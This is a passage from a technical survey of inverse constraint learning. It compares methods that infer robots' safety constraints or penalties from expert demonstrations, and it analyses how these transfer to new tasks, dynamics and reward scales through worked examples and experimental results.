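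Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation, and the experts never did so. The learner had demonstrations for ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints, or taking their maximum, also failed, presumably because a cell that lies on only one task's route looks forbidden in the other nine. A constraint learned from the pooled data approximately matched the maze, and the learned policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks, although the learner never had access to the real walls.

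In simpler tests with one task, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line because Kim and colleagues limited the constraint to linear functions of the relevant quantity. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered these constraints exactly, but its policies were as safe as the expert and got more reward.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Often nobody knows the demonstrators' rewards. Recordings of many drivers, for example, rarely include where each was going or how rushed they were. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that the demonstrations are safe and that every cost is a weighted sum of known features. As in apprenticeship learning, a policy's expected cost is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. If two policies keep this sum within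 a limit, so does any mixture of them. The method therefore permits exactly those policies whose feature expectations are a mixture of the demonstrated ones.

Suppose one driver goes through X on 20% of trips and never through a second place Y, another goes through Y on 20% and never through X, and a third avoids both. A policy that uses each place on 10% of trips is a mixture of the first two, so it is safe. A policy that uses each on 20% is not a mixture of the three drivers' behavior. It may well be safe, but the real rule could be a limit of 20% on the two places together, under which all three drivers could be acting optimally. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the permitted set, there are rewards and constraints that make every demonstration optimal and the policy unsafe, so without further assumptions, no method can permit more and still guarantee safety.

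Kim and colleagues object that this forces the learner to replay what the experts did, and that the learner could do very badly on a new task. They are right if the features record every state and action separately. With coarser features, such as speed and distance to other cars, the learner can take a new route as long as its feature totals are a mixture of those already seen. Their own method can permit more because it also has the rewards and a class of plausible constraints that includes the true one.

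Lindner and colleagues tested their method in random grid worlds with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. It produced safe policies with the original goals, with new goals, and when the share of random moves fell from 20% to zero. They compared it with an idealised imitator that picks the best of the demonstrated policies for each new reward. The imitator was safe until the random moves were removed, which changed how often the demonstrated policies visited the cells. The inferred limits remained valid because they apply to the visits themselves.

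In a driving simulator, the learner was trained only on left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It was also tested in aggressive traffic after training among defensive drivers. It remained safe in both cases, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the permitted set and the car defaulted to stopping before the junction, which was safe there, but some tasks have no safe default.

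### States from which failure is inevitable

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues ask what a constraint learner would recover from nearly perfect data. For a driver trying not to hit trees in a forest, the *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit one. The *backward reachable tube* also contains the states from which nothing the driver does can guarantee avoiding a tree, because wind or other disturbances might push the car the wrong way. A car two metres from a tree and heading for it at full speed is not yet in the failure set, but it is in the tube.

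Their lemma is that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the tube. Entering the tube leads to failure, so a policy that never fails never enters it. The failure set is part of the tube, so avoiding the tube also prevents failure. Both rules therefore permit the same policies, and the best of these is the same for any reward. The same is true of a ban on any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube, so safe demonstrations alone can't show which of these sets the expert has in mind.

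Which one a learner recovers depends on how it chooses. The main theorem considers one round of constraint inference with unlimited data. The learner starts without a constraint and maximises reward plus entropy, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert maximises the same objective but never fails, so it visits every state outside the tube and none inside. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

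$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho^{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho^{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

This is infinite wherever the expert never goes, which is exactly the tube.

The classifier would give the same infinite score to a safe state that the expert never visited. The theorem recovers the tube rather than an over-cautious constraint only because it assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Pooling demonstrations from many tasks makes the assumption more realistic, since only the combined set has to cover the safe states.

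In experiments by Qadri and colleagues, a simulated car had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. They trained experts on about 200 start and goal combinations for each version, ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations, and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

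For the agile car, the tube is hardly larger than the obstacle. Researchers have mostly tested constraint inference on agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues argue that this has given the impression that the method recovers the failure set itself.

### A borrowed braking distance

The difference matters when a constraint learned from one vehicle is used on another. Suppose the expert's car can brake at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. At that speed, the expert therefore stays at least 40 metres from any obstacle ahead, and with good coverage the learned constraint sets the limit at 40 metres.

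A lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If its controller checks only whether the current state is permitted, and starts braking at the 40-metre limit, the lorry will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

The borrowed constraint can still keep the lorry safe if the controller plans ahead with the lorry's own dynamics. The constraint covers every speed, and at 10 m/s, for example, it forbids being closer than 10 metres. A lorry that starts braking $d$ metres from the obstacle has $v^2 = 400 - 5x$ after $x$ metres, so to stay within the constraint it needs

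$$d - x \;\geq\; \frac{400 - 5x}{10}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d \;\geq\; 40 + \frac{x}{2}$$

The lorry stops after 80 metres, so its true limit is that $d$ must be at least 80. Qadri and colleagues show that planning under a borrowed tube is generally safe if some policy can satisfy it, but can also rule out states from which the new machine could still avoid failure.

For example, a sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 20 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the borrowed constraint keeps it 40 metres from the obstacle at that speed. If the learner had recovered the failure set, which here is contact with the obstacle, each vehicle could have computed its own limit.

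Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. At 20 m/s, combining the constraints from the car, the lorry and the sports car would give a limit of 20 metres. The combined constraint approaches the failure set only if some of the machines are very agile, and in this example the lorry does not affect the limit.

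On the original machine, the tube is more useful than the failure set. Every state outside the tube has a safe action, so a controller can check one step at a time, and a learner has fewer policies to search. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which is easier to choose actions with than a reward function but harder to transfer to another system.

### Asking for informative demonstrations

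Additional demonstrations help most if they pass close to the parts of the boundary that are still uncertain. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where the expert starts and finishes. Their method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe how the objective and the constraints balance at an optimal solution. For example, an expert who wants a short path moves straight through open space. If the path bends for no other known reason, an obstacle must be touching it there, and the direction of the bend shows which way the obstacle's surface faces.

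The learner fits a Gaussian process to these contact points. This is a statistical model that predicts the constraint value at every location, with an uncertainty. The learner draws several plausible obstacles from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then looks for a start and a goal for which the shortest safe route between them would touch the obstacle at that point. The right start and goal depend on whether the surface there bulges outwards or curves inwards. Since the shape is unknown, the learner requests a demonstration for each case.

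Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. On three obstacles with a simulated unicycle, their method classified between 99.56% and 100% of test locations correctly, against 94.92% to 99.12% for random choices. With a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, it classified 99.19% correctly, against 94.23% for random choices. Most of the avoided errors were near the obstacles' boundaries, where accuracy matters most for control.

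The simulated experts were optimisation programs whose objective and dynamics the learner knew exactly. A person may take a curved path for reasons other than avoiding an obstacle, and the learner would then infer an obstacle that isn't there. The requested starts and goals need only a 55% probability of being safe, or 30% for some starts, so someone would have to check them before using them on a real machine.

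### Imagined violations

When no more demonstrations can be collected, constraint learners must work from a fixed dataset. To learn what the expert avoids, they have usually needed a second set of recordings, from policies that may break the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces this second set with simulated behaviour.

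Their method first learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's recordings. It then takes 24-step segments of the demonstrations, randomly changes the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict the results. It keeps only the variations predicted to earn more than the expert did, including an estimate of the rewards after the last step. If the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate are exact, each of these variations must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The method trains a neural network to classify these variations as forbidden, and nobody has to carry them out.

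A second part of the training applies a simplified form of the KKT conditions to the expert's steps. It penalises the network for forbidding any of those steps, and for classifying all of them as far from the limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately on five simulated robots. The table shows what share of a mixed set of safe and unsafe steps each learned constraint permits.

| Robot and what is limited | True constraint | Imagined violations only | KKT conditions only | Both |
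|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopping, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Two-legged runner, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walking, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The network forbids everything when it uses only the imagined violations, and it permits too much on four of the five robots when it uses only the KKT conditions. Using both is more accurate on average, but the network is still somewhat too restrictive on all five.

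A method can permit about the right share of steps and still permit the wrong ones. Given one forbidden and one permitted step chosen at random, the combined method scores the forbidden one higher 99% of the time for the two-legged runner, but only about 60% of the time for the hopping robot and the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The learned constraints were nevertheless useful for training policies. Violations fell by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also learned from potentially unsafe recordings. The resulting policies still broke the constraint on 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, which is a lot for a hard constraint. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), against 0.43 for the earlier method. The new method learned the constraint without unsafe data,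 but it trained the robot policies on the potentially unsafe recordings after using the constraint to filter them.

Imagined violations can't reveal the quarry on the two-path map, because driving into it from the long path would lower the agent's return, and the method would discard every variation that entered it. A learner that can request demonstrations could ask for a trip between two places on opposite sides of the quarry and see whether the expert drives around it.

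## Whether a learned penalty can replace a learned constraint

Most of the constraint learners described so far solve three nested problems to find the policy, the Lagrange multiplier and the cost. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained inner loop can take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the multiplier and the cost affect the policy only through their product. If a program learned that product directly, as a penalty to subtract from the known reward, constraint inference would become a form of IRL and could use its algorithms.

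Hugessen and colleagues argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that replacing a learned constraint with a learned penalty loses nothing. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty takes less data to learn but may not keep an agent safe in a new environment. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups intend to use the learned function differently after training.

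### Absorbing the multiplier

Without a separate multiplier, the learner solves a problem with two levels instead of three:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\, r-c)\;-\;J(\pi,\, r-c)\Big]$$

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two-level problem has the same best achievable value as the three-level problem if the class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate costs is a convex cone. The proof relies on the fact that if $c$ is a candidate, so is $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$. The three-level problem can do at least as well as the two-level one because its multiplier can equal 1, and the reverse holds because the product of any cost and multiplier is itself a candidate. On the two-path map, a cost of 0.5 on X with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 1.5 with no multiplier.

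The condition excludes classifiers like that of Anwar and colleagues, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner penalizes only X, and by at most 1, the short path is still worth at least 9, so the learner can't make the long path strictly better without a multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a network with no upper limit on its output. They note that this breaks a condition for Kim and colleagues' guarantees, but large neural networks often break those conditions anyway.

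A second part of the theorem lets the cost be any weighted sum of some features, with positive or negative weights. Any solution to ordinary IRL over the corresponding rewards then also solves the constraint inference problem. This is a stronger equivalence, but it allows negative costs, which are hard to interpret as prohibitions. Every solution to one problem corresponds to a rescaled solution to the other, but both problems usually have many solutions, so neither part of the theorem implies that two programs will return the same cost.

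### Five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which involve a four-legged robot, a two-legged runner, a walker, a swimmer and a cart that balances a pole. Most of the constraints forbid certain horizontal positions. The main baseline is the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method, which adjusts a multiplier during training. Hugessen and colleagues measured the *violation rate*, the share of episodes with at least one violation, and the *feasible reward*, the reward earned before the first violation.

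The basic version of the method is maximum-entropy IRL with the learned cost clipped to between 0 and 20. An improved version, IRL-Plus, drops the clipping and only discourages negative costs. It also penalises the squared cost of the expert's own steps, which should be zero if the expert is safe. It predicts future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward is fixed while the cost keeps changing during training. Periodically resetting the last layer of the cost-predicting network helps it keep up.

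Across five robots, with five training runs each, the basic version had significantly fewer violations than the baseline on three of four summary statistics. IRL-Plus did as well on violations and also had significantly higher feasible reward on all four. Most of its improvement in reward came from the penalty on the expert's squared costs. Results for individual robots varied a lot between runs, and on two of the five, no version was clearly better than the baseline.

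The benchmark had found that methods with a multiplier are more robust to unsafe demonstrations than earlier IRL methods. Hugessen and colleagues repeated this test on the two-legged runner, with datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. A GAIL-based method earned no feasible reward on any dataset. IRL-Plus earned more than the baseline on all three, but the difference was significant only at 20%, and both methods had violation rates near zero. The earlier weakness therefore seems to have come from the particular IRL method and not from the missing multiplier, although the evidence comes from only one robot.

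The comparison with the baseline is confounded because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while the baseline used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They tried to rewrite the baseline with SAC, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tested worked consistently across the robots. They had left out some additions, such as alternating with behaviour cloning, that Kim and colleagues used to make a similar SAC version converge. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the multiplier, and Hugessen and colleagues say they can't conclude that IRL is better in all cases. Still, their method worked reasonably well on every robot after they tuned only one learning rate, choosing between two values.

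*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up by the same group, applies the method to a small self-driving car. The known reward is for speed, and the learned penalty is meant to keep the car in the right-hand lane. In simulation, a car trained with the penalty spent nearly twice as much time in the lane on a large circuit as one trained for speed alone, but it still left the lane at times. Cars trained by ordinary IRL or with a hand-designed reward mostly stayed in the lane but hardly moved. A physical car using the learned policy made a few successful turns on a copy of the small training circuit.

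All of these experiments tested the learned cost on the task or circuit used for training. They are good evidence that a penalty can produce a safe controller there, but they don't test whether it can replace a constraint on a different task or circuit.

### A penalty that is only just large enough

Liu and colleagues use the two-path example to show how a penalty can fail in a new environment. Suppose IRL explains the expert's choice by a penalty of 1.5 on X. The short path is then worth 8.5 and the long path 9, so the agent takes the long path. If roadworks elsewhere reduce the long path's return to 8, the short path is still worth 8.5, so the agent goes through X. An agent prohibited from going through X still takes the long path, for a return of 8.

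The same calculation covers other changes:

| New environment | Short path | Long path | With a penalty of 1.5 on X | With X forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 9 | Long path, 9 against 8.5 | Long path |
| Roadworks on the long path | 10 | 8 | Through X, 8.5 against 8 | Long path |
| All rewards doubled | 20 | 18 | Through X, 18.5 against 18 | Long path |
| Long path closed | 10 | None | Through X, 8.5 | No permitted route |

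The penalty works only while the short path's advantage is below 1.5. Doubling all the rewards, which could just be a change of units, doesn't change which trips are worthwhile. But it doubles the short path's advantage while the penalty stays the same.

If the long path is closed, the prohibition leaves the agent no way to reach the goal. That is the right result if X is a school playground. But if the expert merely dislikes X because the road is bumpy, the agent should probably go through it, so the penalty gives the better result.

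Yue and colleagues work through a similar case on a grid of ten cells with a discount factor of 0.7. Reaching the goal earns 10, and entering a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 3. Going straight through the forbidden cell is worth 1.9, and going round it is worth 2.4. They then double the reward for reaching the goal and make movement partly random in four cells. Going straight is now worth 6.8 and going round 4.0. Doubling the reward would have been enough to make going straight the better route, since going round would be worth 4.8 without the added randomness.

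#### Why training does not settle the size

On the two-path map, any penalty above 1 makes a reward-maximising agent behave exactly like the expert. The learner then has nothing left to correct, so the penalty may stay only just large enough for the training environment.

The maximum-entropy model has no such stopping point, as in the earlier case of ten long trips. For $n$ such trips, the likelihood under a penalty of $p$ on X is

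$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{1-p}}\right)^n$$

For ten trips, this is about 0.9% at $p=1.5$, 83% at $p=5$ and 99.9% at $p=10$. As $p$ grows, the likelihood approaches 1, its value under an outright ban on X, so in this sense a prohibition is the limit of ever larger penalties. But further increases soon make little difference. At $p=10$, an extra unit of penalty raises the log likelihood of each trip by less than 0.0001. A regulariser, a cap on the output or the end of training therefore determines where the penalty stops growing.

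A sufficiently large penalty can replace a hard constraint. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for deterministic systems in which failure, once unavoidable, happens within a limited time. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and achieves as high a return as any safe policy can. In theory this still holds if the penalty is raised further, but in practice a very large penalty can make learning harder.

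How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor. The formula given by Massiani and colleagues includes the factor $\gamma^{-T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. For a delay of 20 steps, this factor is about 8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 87 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so an agent that discounts the future heavily needs a much larger penalty to avoid a delayed failure. A penalty learned in one environment may therefore be too small in another.

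The result doesn't extend to soft constraints. Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same kind of tie as the fair coin toss on the two-path map.

### Fewer samples, but worse transfer

Yue and colleagues study a more general form of penalty, a *reward correction*. This is any function which, when added to the known reward, makes the expert's policy optimal. It can be positive or negative. They compare how many samples a learner needs to estimate the full set of possible corrections, or the full set of possible constraints, to within an error of $\varepsilon$. In both cases the learner can ask about any state and action and observe what happens next and what the expert would do there. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $R$, the required numbers are, up to logarithmic factors, at most

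$$\frac{4\gamma^2R^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\;\;\text{(correction)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\;\;\text{(constraint)}$$

Here $\sigma$ depends on the largest possible rewards and costs, and it increases as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour shrinks. Ignoring $\sigma$ and other constants, the bound for corrections is $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for constraints, or a hundredth of it at $\gamma=0.9$ and about an eleventh at $\gamma=0.7$.

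Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint always takes more samples than learning a correction. It may take more because the program has to work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's behaviour, whereas a correction only has to make the expert's actions optimal. Even a correction that completely cancels the known reward meets the definition, since every policy is then optimal, but it contains no information about what the expert avoids.

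#### The gridworld experiments

Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches on four 49-cell maps. The learner inferred a correction or a constraint in a training environment where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and 5% of moves went in a random direction. In the new environment, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the map, and 10% of moves were random. The forbidden cells stayed the same.

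In training, the correction matched the expert's reward and cost sooner than the constraint did. In the new environments, the corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells on all four maps. With the learned constraints, the costs fell to zero and the rewards approached the expert's.

The goal is the only source of reward on these maps, so making it worth 7 instead of 1 is a change of units, as in the table above. Multiplying the correction by 7 as well would have restored the original balance, apart from the effect of the extra random moves. Yue and colleagues left the correction unchanged, so it counted for less relative to the reward, whereas the constraint was not traded off against reward at a fixed rate.

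They also tested smaller changes. On the first map, with a soft constraint and unchanged dynamics, the correction remained safe when the goal's value rose from 1 to 1.4 but became unsafe at 1.6. The learned constraint was safe at every value tested, up to 2. On the simulated two-legged runner, they raised the rewards by 10% and added random noise to the robot's observations. The correction again reached zero violations sooner in training but failed to prevent them after the change, and the learned constraint transferred better. This test used three training runs and the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method rather than IRL-Plus. It also doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the higher rewards.

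### Using the learned function as a constraint

For a new task, Hugessen and colleagues propose using the learned function as the cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier for it, rather than keeping the penalty fixed. This procedure, which differs from the one Yue and colleagues tested, works in some cases, depending on the type of constraint and the sign of the learned function.

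#### Hard constraints

Suppose the learned cost is never negative and the constraint is hard. For any positive number $k$,

$$J(\pi, kc) = k\,J(\pi, c)$$

and this is zero exactly when $J(\pi,c)$ is zero. A cost of 1.5 on X, a cost of 0.01 and a cost of 1,000 therefore all forbid the same thing. When the roadworks raise the short path's advantage to 2, the procedure for solving the constrained problem increases the multiplier until the short path is no longer worthwhile. With a learned cost of 1.5, any multiplier above 4/3 is enough. The penalty's original size no longer matters, and neither does the point at which training stopped.

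A neural network rarely gives a cost of exactly zero. If it gives the long path a total cost of 0.01, a strict threshold of zero forbids that path too. The user therefore has to allow a small tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the scale of the learned cost. IRL-Plus penalizes the expert's squared costs, which should help by pushing the costs of demonstrated steps towards zero.

#### Soft constraints

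Multiplying the cost by $k$ does change a soft constraint unless someone also multiplies the threshold by $k$:

$$J(\pi, c) \leq \epsilon \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad J(\pi, kc) \leq k\epsilon$$

Learning only the product of the multiplier and the cost isn't enough to determine $k$. Liu and colleagues point out that separating the two requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding it amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They therefore doubt that using IRL would be simpler, though they consider the approach worth studying.

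One way around this is to set the threshold from the expert's own behaviour. If the expert goes through X on 2 trips out of 10, maximum-entropy IRL finds a penalty of 2.39, so the expert's average penalty is 0.48 per trip. An agent that must keep its average at or below 0.48 can use X on at most 20% of trips. Rescaling the penalty rescales the threshold too, so this limit stays the same.

If the short path's return rose from 10 to 12, an agent with the fixed penalty of 2.39 would take it on about 65% of trips. An agent with the threshold would still take it on 20%, because its new multiplier would raise the effective penalty to 4.39. No single penalty gives the right behaviour in both tasks. Lindner and colleagues likewise prove that IRL cannot guarantee safety in constrained problems.

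The 20% limit is right only if a rule restricted the expert. If the expert just dislikes X, the fixed penalty predicts its behaviour correctly. We can't tell from the original demonstrations which explanation is true.

Yue and colleagues give an example in which a transferred soft constraint fails because of its scale. Ignoring discounting, which is the same throughout, a pass through a forbidden cell has a true cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.8. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which also explains why the expert never goes straight through the cell. In the new environment, an agent heading for the cell enters it only 90% of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.9, still above the threshold, but its learned expected cost is 0.765, below it. Reducing the threshold in proportion, to 0.68, would have made the agent take the other route, but the learner cannot discover the right proportion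 from an expert who never enters the cell.

#### Corrections of either sign

A correction can explain the expert's choice without penalizing anything. Suppose the long path crosses a bridge and the learner adds a bonus of 1.5 there instead of a penalty on X. The long path is now worth 10.5 and the short path 10, so the agent behaves exactly like the expert. Turning this correction into a cost gives −1.5 on the bridge and zero everywhere else, including X, so multiplying it by a positive number can't prohibit X.

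Setting the threshold at the expert's own average cost makes things worse. The expert crosses the bridge on every trip, so its average cost is −1.5. To satisfy the constraint, a new agent would have to cross the bridge on every errand, wherever it was going. Negative costs also let an agent compensate for violations. If X had a cost of 1 and each crossing a cost of −1.5, an agent could make up for a trip through X by crossing the bridge more often.

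Hugessen and colleagues' theorem has two parts. The part about convex cones is more useful for safety, because a convex cone can consist of only non-negative costs, while the part that treats constraint inference as ordinary IRL requires costs of both signs. In practice, Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping the learned cost positive, so that it can only discourage behavior. Yue and colleagues' definition of a correction has no such restriction, and the learned corrections on two of their four maps seem to include both positive and negative values.

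Potential shaping causes a related problem because it can spread positive and negative values across harmless states. A user who forbids every state with a negative correction may forbid some that the expert would willingly visit. Restricting the correction's sign helps only if the learner does so while choosing the function. Deleting the bonus on the bridge after training, for example, would leave no correction at all.

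### Separating the task from the constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, had already used IRL to produce a constraint for new tasks. Their method doesn't need to know the expert's reward, only which features the reward for the task may depend on. It infers an overall reward $r$ from the demonstrations and splits it into two parts:

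$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + r_{\text{rest}}(s,a)$$

The overall reward can be split into a task reward and a remainder in many ways. The method looks for the task reward that uses only the permitted features and whose policy is closest to the policy for the overall reward. Whatever this task reward can't explain goes into the remainder. In one experiment, a robot has to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object by more than 15 degrees. The task reward may depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so any preference for keeping the object upright has to go into the remainder.

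For a new task, a person supplies a new task reward, and the method treats $-r_{\text{rest}}$ as a cost. The threshold is the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations, and the agent must stay within it at every step, not just on average. A new multiplier enforces this. If the learned cost doubles, so does the threshold, which removes the scale problem. But a single careless step by the expert can loosen the constraint for the whole task.

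Jang and colleagues learned the tray constraint from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it with other objects and new start and goal positions. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, with a difference of up to 72% from the next best method, the classifier of Anwar and colleagues. In simulations with new walls to follow and new surfaces to wipe, it had the lowest violation rate of the six methods. A physical robot arm trained with the bar also learned to carry a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

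Another experiment suggests why the other methods' constraints transferred badly. In 100 random navigation tasks, those learned constraints were strongly correlated with the true task reward, so they still contained part of the original task. The remainder from Jang and colleagues' method had almost no correlation with that reward. The other methods used a task reward that Jang and colleagues had supplied, and any error in it could have ended up in the learned constraints.

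These results support Hugessen and colleagues' claim that a function learned through IRL can serve as a constraint elsewhere. But the outcome depends heavily on the choice of features. If the expert carries the tray slowly to save energy, and the permitted task features don't include energy use, the method treats that preference as part of the constraint. The threshold also can't fix a correction with the wrong sign. In the bridge example, the highest cost on the expert's path and the cost of X are both zero, so X would be permitted.

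Neither Hugessen and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues report the experiment that would test their disagreement directly. That experiment would involve learning a non-negative cost with and without a multiplier, using the two resulting costs as constraints in the same new environments, and finding a new multiplier for each. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical constraints on sequences of events, has a suitable test procedure. Its experiments transfer each learned constraint to randomly generated environments, train a new policy there and evaluate it on 1,000 trips. The baselines include the methods of Jang and colleagues and of Anwar and colleagues.

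### Where the safety guarantee applies

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint remains safe in a new environment, but only for actions that, in both environments, would earn more than the expert's behaviour and that the expert avoids because of the constraint. The theorem assumes that such actions exist and that the learner's estimate is accurate enough. On the two-path map with roadworks, the guarantee covers going through X, because both before and after the change that route would earn more than the expert's route but is forbidden.

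The theorem doesn't cover the quarry from the previous section, because the quarry isn't tempting in the training environment. Learning a penalty instead would not help, since the demonstrations contain as little evidence for a penalty as for a constraint. The theorem also can't cover a prohibition that exists only in the new environment, such as a ban on entering a newly planted field.

The theorem's proof also assumes that the learned cost falls on the forbidden action itself. But the conditions that define a feasible constraint require only that the action lead to a positive total cost, which may come from a later state. Suppose the learner puts the cost on being in X rather than on the step into X. If a diversion made the same step lead to Y, another forbidden place, the learned constraint would not stop the agent from taking it. To transfer safely between environments with different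 dynamics, the learner also needs evidence about Y.

A separate theorem by Yue and colleagues shows that an agent loses little reward under a transferred constraint if the old and new dynamics are similar and the learned cost would already work well with the new rewards under the old dynamics. It assumes that the true constraint is unchanged and that the agent keeps exploring every permitted state. The theorem measures the loss with a multiplier chosen for the new task, and Hugessen and colleagues would use their learned cost the same way. The result applies whether the cost came from a three-level or a two-level method. But because the theorem requires similar dynamics, it gives little assurance for a constraint learned on an agile car and transferred to a heavy lorry.

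## What each method assumes about the expert

A constraint can also fail on a new task because the learner misunderstood the expert. The expert may take the long path because X is forbidden, out of habit, or because nobody mentioned the short path. The three methods depend on different assumptions about the expert's reasons.

| | Imitation learning | IRL | Constraint inference |
|---|---|---|---|
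| Must the expert be optimal? | No, but the imitator will only be about as good | Yes, or suboptimal in the way the model assumes | Yes, or nearly so, within the constraint |
| Must the learner know the reward? | No | No | Usually |
| Must every demonstration be safe? | No, but the imitator repeats violations | No, but violations reduce the inferred penalty | Yes for a hard constraint, only on average for a soft one |
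| What must the demonstrations cover? | The states the imitator will reach | Choices that distinguish the possible rewards | Permitted states that new tasks need, and choices where the constraint costs the expert reward |
| May the dynamics change later? | Not safely | Yes, if the learner has pinned down the reward closely enough | Yes, if the constraint describes the failure itself or the controller plans ahead |
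| Must the learner interact with the environment? | Not for behaviour cloning, but for DAgger and GAIL | Usually, unless it has a model | Usually, unless it has a model |

There are exceptions. Lindner and colleagues' method needs only safe demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues' single-task guarantee also holds for a suboptimal expert.

### What happens to a mistake

Suppose X is harmless and the expert takes the long path only because they don't know about the short one. A clone will also take the long path and lose as much by it as the expert does.

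IRL treats the oversight as evidence of a penalty on X. With the regulariser from the earlier example, ten long trips produce a penalty of about 3.2. An agent with this penalty avoids X for no good reason, but it will still go through X if the long path closes, because the short path is worth 6.8 even after the penalty.

Constraint inference treats the oversight as a prohibition. In Scobee and Sastry's model, ten long trips in a row are extremely unlikely if the expert is free to use X. If the learner starts by considering a ban on X and no constraint equally likely, it ends up giving the ban a probability of 99.9998%. An agent that obeys the ban can't reach the goal when the long path closes, even though a harmless route is available.

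The learner is so confident because its model leaves out the possibility of an oversight. Suppose it had started with a probability of 45% for a ban, 45% for no constraint and an informed expert, and 10% for an oversight, meaning no constraint and an expert who doesn't know the short path. An oversight predicts ten long trips just as well as a ban does, so after those trips the ban would have a probability of about 82% and the oversight about 18%. A thousand more long trips would barely change these figures. It would be more useful to show the expert the short path and see whether they take it.

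It is easier to tell whether the short path is banned if the expert occasionally notices it. If they notice it on one trip in ten and then take it 73% of the time when it is allowed, the chance of ten long trips without a ban is 47%. A learner that accounted for this would give the ban a probability of only 68%. More trips would help, because the expert would eventually take the short path if it were allowed.

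Now suppose X really is forbidden and the expert carelessly goes through it once in ten trips. A clone learns to do the same. Maximum-entropy IRL finds a penalty of $1+\ln 9 \approx 3.2$, and an agent that maximises the corrected reward never goes through X, so in this case IRL removes the mistake. A method that infers hard constraints does worst. The demonstrations now include every state on both paths, so it can't forbid any of them, and an agent that maximises the known reward takes the short path, through X, on every trip. A soft-constraint method avoids this by allowing X on a tenth of trips.

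### Why behaviour alone can't reveal mistakes

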